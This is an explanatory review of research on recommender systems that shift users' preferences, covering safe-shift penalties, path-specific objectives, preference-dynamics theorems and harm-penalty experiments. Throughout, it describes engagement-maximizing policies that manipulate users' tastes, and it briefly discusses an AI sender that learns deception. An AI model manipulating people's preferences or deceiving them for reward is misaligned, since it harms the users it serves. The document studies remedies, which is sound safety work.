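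Researchers can avoid the choice model by measuring changes in behaviour. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) does this with Amazon book data, using a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. Carroll and colleagues also mention measuring behaviour, but point out that this provides no estimate of the preferences behind it. Researchers therefore can't use such a measure to distinguish a change in taste from a change in circumstances, such as a broken boiler.

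## Simulated tests of training with a preference-shift penalty

To train a recommender against unwanted preference shifts, a program has to score the shifts it predicts. Carroll and colleagues listed some changes they were willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and scored policies by how far their effects departed from these, instead of trying to define a bad shift. They left the list incomplete on purpose, so some policies with poor scores will be harmless. They meant a poor score to be a reason to investigate a policy before release, but training can also use it as a penalty.

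The paper uses two safe shifts. One is no shift, where a user keeps her initial preferences. The other is the natural shift, approximated by the preferences she would have had under a random recommender.

### A distance that can be negative

The distance from a safe shift compares two valuations of the same items. The program takes the items a user picks under the policy, values them by her actual preferences, and subtracts their value under her safe preferences:

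D = the average of Σₜ (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ),

where xₜ is the item she picks at step t, uₜ is her actual preferences and vₜ is her safe preferences. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

As an invented example, suppose two numbers describe a reader's preferences. The first is how much she values long articles. The second is positive if she likes a lurid tone and negative if she likes a dry one. Her safe preferences are (0.6, −0.8), and the policy has changed them to (0.6, 0.8).

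| Article she picks | Value to her now | Value under safe preferences | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurid, medium length (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Long, neutral tone (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Dry, medium length (0, −1) | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1.6 |

Her taste has changed by the same amount in every row. An ordinary distance is never negative and is zero only when nothing has changed. This formula instead measures how much the policy gains from the change, or how much more she values her picks than her safe self would. That may be the right quantity for removing the incentive to change her taste, because a system that gains nothing from the change has no reason to cause it. But it can miss side effects. A policy that reversed her taste in tone and then showed her only long, neutral articles would have a distance of zero under this formula.

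When the safe preferences are uncertain, the program averages over them, which also loses information. Suppose the reader would naturally have come to love either lurid headlines, at (0, 1), or dry reporting, at (0, −1), with equal probability. A lurid article is worth 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so its average value is zero, the same as for a reader who is indifferent to tone.

According to the paper, other measures could easily replace this one. The angle between uₜ and vₜ, for instance, would show the same change in all three rows of the table. But the chosen formula makes the training objective very simple.

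### Three scores for the same picks

Let A be the total value of a user's picks under her actual preferences, I their value under her initial preferences, and N their value under her natural ones. The two distances are A − I and A − N. Subtracting them from engagement with weights ν₁ and ν₂ gives

A − ν₁(A − I) − ν₂(A − N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)A + ν₁I + ν₂N.

If the weights add up to less than 1, dividing everything by (1 − ν₁ − ν₂) doesn't change which policy is best. An engineer can therefore drop the distances and maximize A plus some multiple of I and some multiple of N. Carroll and colleagues gave all three scores equal weight, which amounts to

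A + I + N = 3A − (A − I) − (A − N).

With these weights, a point of distance costs as much as a third of a point of engagement. (The paper's pseudocode adds the distance to the reward where the derivation subtracts it. This looks like a misprint, because the reported results fit the subtraction.)

The three scores match three of the eight objectives that Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared two years later. A is real-time reward, I is initial reward, and N is natural-shifts reward, except that N uses a random recommender in place of inaction. The 2022 paper defends the mixture as a hedge, arguing that because nobody knows how heavily to penalize preference shifts, a policy should do reasonably well under several plausible definitions of value. Current systems implicitly apply no penalty, which the researchers consider clearly wrong.

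The hedge removes the incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him conspiracy content at all three steps scores 100 under his real-time preferences, but −300 under his initial preferences and −300 under his natural ones, for a total of −500. Doing nothing scores 30 on each measure, for a total of 90. The gap widens with each further step, so converting him isn't worthwhile over any horizon.

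The mixture fails for the woman who prefers inaction in both of her cognitive states but scores everything 20 points higher in one of them. Influencing her twice and then stopping scores 45 on real-time reward and 5 on each of the other two measures, for a total of 55. Constant inaction scores 15 on each, for a total of 45. Influencing her lowers two of the three scores, but the gain in real-time reward outweighs those losses. For Derek, the unhappy poet, two of the three scores are higher with the encouragement that makes him miserable, so the mixture may harm him as well.

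### Training on the simulated users themselves

A disappointing result could come from a poor objective or from errors in the learned user model. To separate these causes, the researchers first trained policies directly on the simulated users and scored them with the oracle, which uses the true rules of preference change.

The researchers trained four policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Two were myopic (γ = 0) and two had a long horizon (γ = 0.99), and one of each kind was trained with the penalty. Every policy chose among six slates, each concentrated on a different part of the circle of content, so none could show the even slate that the random recommender uses. To speed up training, the researchers supplied the oracle's estimates of each user's initial, current and natural preferences, which no real platform has.

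The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs, with standard errors below 0.1. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

| Value of users' picks under | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
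| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy trained without a penalty earned the most engagement. But the items its users ended up with had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences or by the preferences they would have developed naturally. A long-horizon policy trained with the penalty did far better on both measures.

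The penalty reduced the engagement score by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but few companies would agree. The drop is smaller for a platform that currently optimizes one response at a time, because the penalized long-horizon policy scores only about 8% below the unpenalized myopic policy.

Adding the penalty to the myopic policy raised engagement by about 9%. A myopic policy ignores how its choices affect later steps, so changing its objective can, by chance, leave users with tastes that are easier to serve. The researchers describe the behaviour of penalized myopic policies as somewhat arbitrary, so it would be unwise to expect the same gain elsewhere.

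An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), argues against making systems myopic to avoid manipulation, because myopic systems can still cause unwanted shifts and myopia artificially limits what a system can do. The results support the first reason, since the unpenalized myopic policy also caused shifts that were far from both safe shifts. They support the second only if the sum is the right measure of value. The penalized long-horizon policy beat the penalized myopic one on the sum, by 16.05 to 12.90, but users valued its picks less, at 5.28 against 6.20. Its advantage on the sum came from how its picks rated under preferences that users had earlier or might have developed.

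The penalized long-horizon policy also has a negative "distance" from initial preferences, 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. Its users picked items that would have suited their initial selves better than their current ones, and their natural selves less well, at 4.57. One would expect this pattern if the policy kept serving people's old tastes and slowed their natural drift away from them. That would be a mild case of the lock-in that initial reward can cause, although these totals can't show how each user's preferences changed.

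### Training in the learned model

A real platform has no oracle, and the researchers think letting a partly trained policy experiment on real users would be costly and risky, so their method trains policies in the learned user model. The program simulates slates and picks as it does for forecasts, and it rewards each pick with the sum of its values under the model's estimates of the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

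Carroll and colleagues trained long-horizon policies in both ways and scored each of them twice, with the oracle and with the learned model.

| Trained on | Penalty | Engagement, oracle | Engagement, learned model | Sum, oracle | Sum, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | No | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Simulated users | Yes | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model | No | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
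| Learned model | Yes | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized policy did almost as well when trained in the learned model, reaching a true sum of 15.52 instead of 16.05. This is the paper's most encouraging result for practical use because it suggests that the penalty can tolerate some error in the forecasts.

When both policies are trained on the learned model, the penalty lowers engagement by about 14% (from 6.40 to 5.48). The gap is smaller than before mainly because the unpenalized policy is worse at raising engagement when it trains on an imperfect model. The penalized policy gets about as much engagement as before.

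The learned model also underestimates how much the penalty reduces engagement. For the two policies trained on the simulated users, it estimates a 3% loss, when the true loss is 30%.

The learned model rated both penalized policies well above both unpenalized ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalized policies. It rated the one trained in the learned model higher (15.15 against 14.87), although that policy's true sum is lower (15.52 against 16.05). The ranking was therefore not fully preserved, although the researchers emphasize that it was. A small reversal is unsurprising, since a policy that trains in a model can learn to exploit the model's errors.

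The learned model's larger errors favour the policies that the penalty is meant to catch. It overrates the two unpenalized policies by 2.58 and 3.81 points, and underrates the penalized ones by 1.18 and 0.37. Under natural preferences, it gives both unpenalized policies positive scores when their true scores are negative. If a company or regulator required only that this score be above zero, both manipulative policies would pass. The paper doesn't report learned-model scores for the myopic policies, so it's unclear whether the ranking would also hold for policies that are closer together.

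### How far the results can be trusted

The penalized policy's high sum is weak evidence that the penalty helps users, because the policy was trained to maximize that sum. The result does show that training succeeded and that, in this environment, one policy can do reasonably well on all three scores.

Comparing the two unpenalized policies provides a more independent check, since neither was trained on the safe-shift scores. The sum is 35% lower for the long-horizon policy than for the myopic one, and plots of users' true preferences are consistent with this difference. In the plots, the long-horizon policy moves users far from where they began and gathers them in one small region, while the myopic policy does the same to a lesser degree. In similar plots, users of the penalized long-horizon policy stay closer to both safe courses. But these comparisons are visual, and the paper gives no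 separate measure of how far preferences moved, such as an average angle.

The researchers also chose to weight the three scores equally, and they report no other weights. The published scores allow a partial check of other weights. If engagement has weight 1 and the other two scores each have weight w, the unpenalized long-horizon policy is the best of the four when w is below about 0.16. The penalized myopic policy is best between 0.16 and 0.23, and the penalized long-horizon policy is best above that. The case for a penalty therefore doesn't depend on equal weights. But a policy trained with w at 0.1 might avoid most of the preference shift and lose little engagement, or it might behave just like the unpenalized policy. Finding out would take training new policies at several weights.

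The environment also favours the method, because it rewards moving users to 270 degrees. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may lack this property. The unpenalized policy probably earned much of the engagement lost to the penalty by moving users. The loss on a real platform would depend on how much more engagement some tastes produce than others, so the 30% figure can't be applied there.

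The researchers don't claim that the results would carry over to real users, whose preferences may also change through their beliefs about the world. Predicting such changes might require much more data and more varied data.

A penalty based on safe shifts also discourages good changes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, which has the same first author, criticizes earlier work for equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. A score based only on initial preferences would come close to doing that. The 2022 paper accepts penalizing some harmless policies as a risk-averse design choice.

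This defence suits a news feed better than a tutoring program, whose purpose is to change what pupils want. Designers could add the intended change to the list of safe shifts, since the framework allows any number of entries. But they would then have to decide which changes are good, at least for that subject, which the method was meant to avoid.

### Users who can leave, and later work

The simulated users had to pick something from every slate, even when the recommendations were random. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) simulated a news platform whose users can leave. Each ignored recommendation lowers a user's satisfaction, and a user whose satisfaction falls below a threshold may quit. With random recommendations, users began to leave after about 30 items, and all 1,000 had left by about 80 items. A simple policy that learned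 which category each user clicked most, and then kept showing it, retained nearly everyone for 500 items.

Political beliefs changed little under the random feed in this simulation, partly because users left early and Sparr assumed that content has more influence on people who have clicked more. A random feed could therefore make natural preferences look stable only because people stop paying attention to it. Sparr set the rules for leaving without real data, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, Kalra found that people used a real platform less when it showed them random posts, which suggests that the problem is real.

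Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a "pick nothing" option to every slate. This would make the clicks more realistic, but it wouldn't establish a user's natural preferences after she has left. That would require a baseline that describes her life without the service.

Sparr didn't test a preference-shift penalty, but one of his agents illustrates what such a penalty could rule out. The agent earned reward only for clicks on moderate content, and he presents it as an example of "good" manipulation, meant to reduce polarization. If it succeeded, its users would value moderate articles more than they would have naturally, so the agent would incur the penalty.

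Users may also limit a recommender's influence. In the model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), someone who clicks on everything ends up with opinions biased towards the recommendations, while someone who steadily clicks less eventually returns to her initial opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) finds that a user who adapts her clicking can limit her expected drift better than one who follows a fixed rule, even when everyone else remains passive. A user model trained on logs from passive users would not capture this resistance and could overestimate how far a policy would shift a reactive user's preferences.

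As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the penalty experiment with real users. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) shows that adding a penalty for harm may leave the best policy unchanged if the designer ignores how preferences develop. This supports the 2022 paper's approach of modeling preference change before choosing a penalty.

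Learned simulators have also improved, though mostly for other purposes. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation policy in a learned model of user engagement. When the researchers altered a user's history, the simulator predicted much less interest in related items, so it responds to signs of changed preferences. In ten-turn runs, the trained policy earned more reward than a large language model without this training, and more than a policy trained to imitate good answers. But the simulator assigned those rewards, and the paper warns against treating it as an oracle for human behaviour. The learned model in the 2022 experiment, for example, overrated the policies that manipulated users most.

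## Simulated tests of removing the incentive to change preferences

A penalty reduces a policy's reward when the policy shifts people's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues propose a less intrusive method, which does not punish these shifts but gives the system no credit for any reward it gains through them. A recommender trained this way might still alter someone's tastes, but it would have no incentive to do so.

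### Delicate state and stability

The method divides everything a system can affect into two parts. Farquhar and colleagues call one part delicate state, and preferences would normally belong to it. Specifying a reward for delicate state is hard, and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Political views are an example, because there may be no acceptable ranking of them to build a reward from. A share price can be delicate even when a trading firm knows exactly which price it would like, because the law may forbid its software to push the price there. The rest is robust state, which the system may influence to increase its reward.

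Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to have bad effects. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being fumbled with, or even used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many different ways. Kalra's survey in India, which found no difference in political attitudes between people with random and personalized feeds, is consistent with this. But stability is hard to prove, because a single harmful case could still refute it after any number of harmless ones.

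### Cutting one path in the diagram

The simplest version needs a diagram with three nodes: posts, opinion and clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on some posts more than others. A second path runs from posts to opinion and from there to clicks. An ordinary recommender gets credit for clicks that arrive by either route. A path-specific objective counts only the direct route. It scores a choice of posts a by

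E[clicks(a, Z_ā)] instead of E[clicks(a, Z_a)],

where Z_a is the opinion the user would have after seeing those posts, and Z_ā is the opinion she would have after some default choice ā. The recommender's actual choice can't affect Z_ā, so changing her opinion can't raise the score.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives the example of a site that suggests five posts in a row. A visitor who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. Visitors click on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on their first panda post with probability 0.4. Anyone who clicks on a panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

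| Sequence | Expected clicks if opinions change | Expected clicks with the original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The ordinary objective favours pandas because 40% of visitors will click five times. The path-specific objective, which uses the right-hand column, favours cats because the score for panda posts falls when the fondness they would create is left out.

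Over several steps, a system can also influence preferences indirectly. The posts it shows may bring a reader back more often, and those visits may then change her tastes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows into later preferences from both the system's actions and the robust state.

### Choosing the default course

Designers still have to specify how preferences would develop by default. A policy baseline, the most principled of the three options, simulates preferences under a policy that the designers trust, so it requires a good simulator of the whole system, including users. A state baseline needs only a rule for how preferences usually change from one step to the next. A fixed state, the crudest option, holds preferences where they were at some moment, such as the start. It works best when designers can record those preferences and expect them to change little.

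A poor default can do harm even when the incentive to change preferences is gone. With a fixed state, the video service from the earlier example would continue to score betting clips as though the gambler still loved them, and the clips might well keep him interested.

Everitt and colleagues had earlier suggested a version of the fixed state, in which a recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. That model must not learn the effects of earlier posts, so they propose training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered alone. The commenter on the Alignment Forum objects that learning from one post per user would discard much of the training data. Platforms also have to pool clicks from many people to model any one of them, which makes it hard to separate original opinions from influenced ones.

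Whichever default designers choose, the imputed preferences must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. If those preferences change with the real effects of the system's actions, the objective is the same as the ordinary one.

### Why experiments can't supply the score

An experiment can measure a path-specific effect over a single step, but usually not over several, however large the experiment is. Suppose today's article makes a reader more likely to return tomorrow. Her return affects tomorrow's clicks, which should count toward the score, and her later tastes, which should be treated as if they had developed by default. Computing the score therefore requires combining her clicks if she returns with the tastes she would have had if she had stayed away. Randomizing readers into two groups doesn't reveal this combination, because no reader both returns and stays away.

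A simulator can generate both histories by reusing its random draws, but with real people, researchers would need further assumptions about how the two histories relate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even inaccurate estimates remove the incentive, as long as the default doesn't depend on the action. Inaccurate estimates would still make the recommendations worse.

### Barging past someone for ice cream

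Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a very small simulated world. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route takes too much time and earns a reward of only 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earn 1 and finish | Earn 1 and finish |
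| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earn 10 and finish |
| Barge | The person falls in; earn 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The person's position is the delicate state, so the path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path. Under that calculation the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. If the penalty for pushing the person is 11 points, the standard agent's behaviour scores 10 − 11 = −1, while the path-specific agent's still scores 1. Designers could have added a penalty for pushing to the reward here, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can specify the right penalty.

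The researchers also tested an agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. If it accidentally knocks the person into the river, it takes the short way, because the calculation now starts from the person's new position. It earns 1.43 points on average, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for accidental barging. Farquhar and colleagues say designers would in many cases want an agent to adapt like this.

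Adapting is more troubling when it involves preferences. A recommender with no incentive to change Bob's preferences might still turn him into a conspiracy theorist by accident. If it then takes his new preferences as its fixed state, it will keep showing him conspiracy content because that is what he now prefers. Initial reward can cause the same lock-in.

### The news simulation and context swapping

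The second test uses the environment that Krueger and colleagues built to study hidden incentives. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the program draws a user, and more loyal types turn up more often. The recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks according to her interests. Two things then change:

- Her type's loyalty changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
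- Her type's interest in that kind of article rises by 0.003, and the program rescales all the type's interests so that their squares still add up to 1.

Typically, one type makes up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

Krueger and colleagues had already tried a remedy called context swapping. It trains many recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the environment, and moves every recommender to a different copy at each step. If a recommender gives up clicks now to make its users easier to predict, the benefit goes to the next recommender assigned to that copy.

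Context swapping worked well in a simpler test, a game in which cooperating loses a learner half a point now but gains it a full point at the next step. Learners trained only for immediate reward should never cooperate, but copying the most successful ones often produced cooperation anyway. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without copying, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the simulation become different from one another, so a good recommendation in one may be a bad one in another.

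Farquhar and colleagues kept the outer loop that replaces weak recommenders with copies of strong ones, but changed the score that determines which ones are kept. The new score measures how well each recommender would have performed if users' preferences had followed the default course. They tried all three defaults, with a uniformly random recommender as the policy baseline, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They left loyalty out of the delicate state, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

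All three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the random baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted more in the end.

These results are encouraging about how much is lost by removing the incentive, but the test conditions were easy. The program could read users' preferences directly and replace them with default ones, whereas a platform would have to estimate both. The test also changed only how the outer loop selected recommenders, so it doesn't show how the objective would work for a recommender that itself plans over a long horizon, where the incentive to change people is more direct.

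### Drift without an incentive

Preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, as they did under random recommendations. They drifted faster when the recommender was accurate, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

The update rule explains both results. Suppose there are only two topics, and a user's interests in them start at 0.80 and 0.60. If an accurate recommender shows her favourite topic 300 times, her interests become about 0.96 and 0.27. If the recommender chooses between the topics at random, they become about 0.76 and 0.65. The random feed evens out her interests, while the accurate one moves them much further apart. The accurate recommender does this without planning, just by showing her what she likes best at each step.

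Preferences in this environment are not stable, and removing the incentive to change them doesn't stop them from shifting. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the same could happen outside a simulation. The content that most interests someone, given their current world-view, might also radicalize them, in which case a system that only tried to interest them would radicalize them as a side effect. The objective would also fail to protect Derek, the would-be poet, if the default course left him ambitious.

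How often this happens to real people is an empirical question that the simulation can't help answer, because its drift is built in. The frequency probably differs between a taste for celebrity clips and a religious belief.

### When another variable gives the change away

The objective can also fail if something designers left outside the delicate state reveals what is inside it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, warned that removing an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for the first.

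Armstrong and Gorman consider a mobile game in which a program chooses opponents for new players and earns reward when they buy expensive weapons. If it matches a beginner with a strong player who carries a flashy mace, the beginner loses, overrates the mace and buys one. To prevent this, the designers make the program predict purchases as if the beginner's ranking of weapons hadn't changed. But the match also teaches him how to fight with a mace, and the designers didn't hold that knowledge fixed.

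In the program's data, players who have learned to use a mace also overrate it, so the data can't show whether people buy maces because they overrate them or because they know how to use them. If the program learns the second explanation, it will predict a sale even with the original ranking restored, and will keep making the same manipulative matches. The data include no players with the new knowledge and the old ranking, so nothing in the data corrects this prediction.

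A news platform could easily run into the same problem. If its objective holds a reader's taste for lurid stories at its default but treats the accounts she follows as robust state, the new accounts she follows will reveal the taste that the objective is meant to exclude. Holding the followed accounts at their default as well would help, but each additional variable held at its default leaves the platform with less information for serving her.

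### Compared with a penalty

The two approaches nearly coincide when the penalty on distance from natural preferences is heavy enough to cancel the credit for engagement, leaving only the value of a user's picks under her natural preferences. They still differ because the penalized score uses the picks she makes after her preferences have shifted, whereas the path-specific score simulates the picks she would have made with her natural preferences.

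A reader might naturally value dry reporting at 0.8 and lurid headlines at 0.2, and pick the one she prefers 92% of the time. If a feed swaps these two values and then offers her one article of each kind, she will mostly pick the lurid one. Her pick is then worth 0.25 on average by her natural preferences. The path-specific score is calculated for a simulated reader who still mostly picks the dry article, so it is 0.75, the same as if the feed had not changed her values. The penalty can therefore capture a side effect that the path-specific objective leaves out. A penalty on the size of the shift would capture it even if her picks stayed the same.

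On the other hand, the path-specific objective doesn't give a system a reason to resist welcome changes, as a penalty can. It also has no weight to tune, although designers still have to choose a default course and decide which parts of a person are delicate.

Neither approach suits a system whose purpose is to change people. A penalized tutor might still teach if the reward for teaching exceeded the penalty, but a tutor whose only reward came through a delicate state would learn nothing once the incentive to change that state was removed. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found the second problem in a small game where one player sees a number and sends a message, and the other bets on the number. The sender earns points only through the other player's bet. Once a path-specific objective had cut the path from message to bet, every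 message scored the same, and the sender never learned to report the number honestly.

The researchers also tried shielding, which checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps the last safe policy if the check fails. The shielded sender learned the best honest policy. In a second game, where the sender also had direct rewards, both methods produced honest behaviour. But shielding required a safe policy to start from, a formal definition of deception, and a program that could check every possible situation. For preference shifts, even writing the definition would reopen the dispute over which changes are acceptable, which Farquhar and colleagues hoped to avoid.

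## Recommending under an explicit equation for how preferences change

Researchers tested penalties and path-specific objectives in simulations, which show only what happened under particular settings. Other researchers assume a short equation for how preferences change and derive what a policy will do. Their theorems hold for every user and catalogue that meets the stated conditions, provided that people change as the equation describes.

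### A rule that pulls people towards what they like

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern represent a user's preferences as an arrow p of length 1, and each item as another such arrow, q. The user's liking for the item is p · q, which lies between −1 and 1. After she sees the item, her preferences become

p + η (p · q) q, rescaled to length 1,

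where η measures how easily recommendations influence her. Items she likes pull her preferences towards them, and items she dislikes push them away.

Suppose a reader's preferences are (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is her interest in politics and the second her interest in local news. She sees a purely political article, (1, 0), and η is 0.5. Her liking for the article is 0.8, so the first number rises by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, giving (1.2, 0.6), or (0.89, 0.45) after rescaling. An article with the opposite profile, (−1, 0), would have had the same effect, because she would have disliked it and her preferences would have moved away from it.

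If the site keeps showing her political articles, her liking for them passes 0.99 after five. Even a reader who starts at 0.1 reaches 0.98 after ten. Maximizing liking is therefore almost trivial in this model. The recommender can choose any item the user likes slightly and repeat it forever. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from a perfect score then never exceeds a fixed limit. This strategy needs almost no information about the user, because her preferences shift toward the item.

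If the recommender instead shows each user the item closest to her tastes, the tastes of all users near that item converge on it. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". It differs from polarization, which appears in similar models where everyone sees the same content and the population splits towards two poles.

### Keeping preferences where they started

Dean and Morgenstern propose a different objective, which scores each step by p · p₀, a measure of how closely the user's current preferences match her initial ones. The score is 1 if her preferences haven't changed. Preferences in this model change only in response to recommendations, so the starting-state baseline and the no-service baseline are the same. For people whose preferences would have changed anyway, the objective risks interfering with that change, as any starting-state baseline does.

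Showing the closest available item doesn't achieve this goal. Suppose the site has only two kinds of article, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The reader likes the second kind more, at 0.96, but showing her only that kind would gradually shift her preferences to (0.6, 0.8).

The solution is to choose items at random, with probabilities that balance their pulls. For this reader, the site should show the first kind 36% of the time and the second kind 64%. On average, each update then lengthens her preference arrow without turning it, and the rescaling undoes the lengthening. If chance turns the arrow slightly, later articles tend to turn it back. In general, the probabilities αᵢ must make p₀ the dominant eigenvector of the matrix Σᵢ αᵢqᵢqᵢᵀ, the direction the matrix stretches most.

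This stability means that the reader sees articles she likes less. Her liking for the articles in the mix averages 0.90, whereas her liking for the closest article would start at 0.96 and rise towards 1.

The proof also assumes that the recommender knows the user's initial preferences, that the catalogue contains items on different sides of them, and that her sensitivity to recommendations declines over time. If her sensitivity stays constant, her preferences keep moving around the target without settling. Dean and Morgenstern show that the recommender can in principle infer her initial preferences from her reactions, if the items she has seen cover every dimension of taste, but they leave estimation from noisy reactions to future work.

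The same calculation works for other targets that a mix of items can produce, so a platform that could use it to keep people's preferences from changing could also use it to steer them.

### Why a harm penalty can change nothing

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, by Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues at Cornell, Meta and Northeastern University, has a different goal. Its recommender never shows harmful items, but a user who rejects its suggestions picks something from the whole internet, which may be harmful. The policy maximizes

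P(click) − λ · P(harm),

where λ is the weight on harm. If h is the share of harmful items among her choices elsewhere, then P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) · h.

If preferences are fixed, recommendations can't change h. When h is 0.1, for example, raising the chance of a click from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the chance of harm from 0.04 to 0.03. The recommendations most likely to be clicked are therefore also the least harmful, so the policy that maximizes clicks is still optimal after adding a harm penalty, whatever the value of λ.

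The penalty starts to matter once people drift towards what they consume, which the paper calls attraction. A user's new profile is a weighted average of her inherent tastes, the item she has just chosen and her current profile. In the main test, the weights for a harmless item are 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35. A viewer whose inherent and current taste for violence is 0.2, and who watches a film at 0.8, moves to

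0.15 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.5.

A fairly violent film that the platform considers harmless can thus make worse films elsewhere more attractive to her, which raises h.

Chee and colleagues judge each policy by the profile the user eventually settles into. Alternating optimization is an obvious way to search for a good policy, but λ has no effect on the recommendations it picks. The program picks the best recommendations for the current profile, calculates where they would lead the user, and repeats both steps with the new profile. Because the first step treats the profile as fixed, it always picks the most clickable items.

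Suppose this procedure settles on film A, which gets clicks 80% of the time but leaves h at 0.3. Film B would get clicks 75% of the time and leave h at 0.1. The chance of harm is 0.06 with A and 0.025 with B. If λ is 100, A scores −5.2 and B scores −1.75. If λ is 1,000, the scores are −59.2 and −24.25. The loss from choosing A over B grows without limit as λ rises, which is why the paper calls alternating optimization arbitrarily bad.

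The researchers' own method changes the recommendation probabilities in small steps, each in the direction that most improves the objective. Finding this direction requires calculating how a small policy change would move the settled profile. There is no formula for the settled profile, but the implicit function theorem gives its movement from the equation it satisfies. In one dimension, if a policy change directly moves the profile by 0.1, and half of any movement feeds back into further movement, the profile moves by 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 in total. The method may still stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

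### The film test and the 77% figure

Chee and colleagues estimated the tastes of 100 users and the features of 100 popular films in each of five genres from MovieLens ratings. They counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. The label is convenient, but a film with a lot of swearing doesn't necessarily harm an adult who enjoys it. The test is semi-synthetic, because the starting profiles come from real ratings while the equations generate all later clicks and changes in taste.

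The improvement of "up to 77%" comes from science fiction, with λ at 100.

| Policy | Objective | Chance of a click | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method | −2.93 | 0.81 | 0.037 |
| Best policy for fixed preferences | −4.62 | 0.75 | 0.054 |
| Alternating optimization | −4.77 | 0.74 | 0.055 |
| Random recommendations | −12.49 | 0.39 | 0.129 |

The figure compares the gradient method's objective with that of random recommendations, which few platforms would use. The gradient method improves on the best policy for fixed preferences by about 37% and on alternating optimization by about 39%. For fantasy films, alternating optimization does almost exactly as well as the gradient method and gets slightly more clicks.

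The gradient method beats the fixed-preference policy on both clicks and harm in all five genres. It does so by recommending films that are unlike the harmful ones and that users come to like more over time. Part of its success comes from changing users' tastes. The objective doesn't penalize this change, but Carroll and colleagues' penalty would. The method's advantage also depends on how impressionable the simulated users are, and it shrinks when their inherent tastes have more weight.

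### Users who ration their clicks

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh make the user responsible for limiting drift. Opinions run from −1 to 1. If a user clicks on a recommendation, her next opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion, her current one and the recommendation. If she doesn't click, the average includes only her initial and current opinions.

With weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, which the researchers use in one simulation, a single click on content at 1 moves a user from −1 to 0. If she ignores the next recommendation, she moves back to −0.8. If she instead always clicks, she settles at about 0.11.

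A reactive user starts with some probability of clicking and a tolerance for drift. Whenever her opinion is further from its starting point than she tolerates, she divides her clicking probability by a fixed number, such as 1.2, and she never raises it again. If constant clicking would take her beyond her tolerance, her clicking probability almost surely falls to zero in the long run. She protects her opinion by eventually giving up the content, which is worthwhile only if she cares enough about drift compared with what she gets from it.

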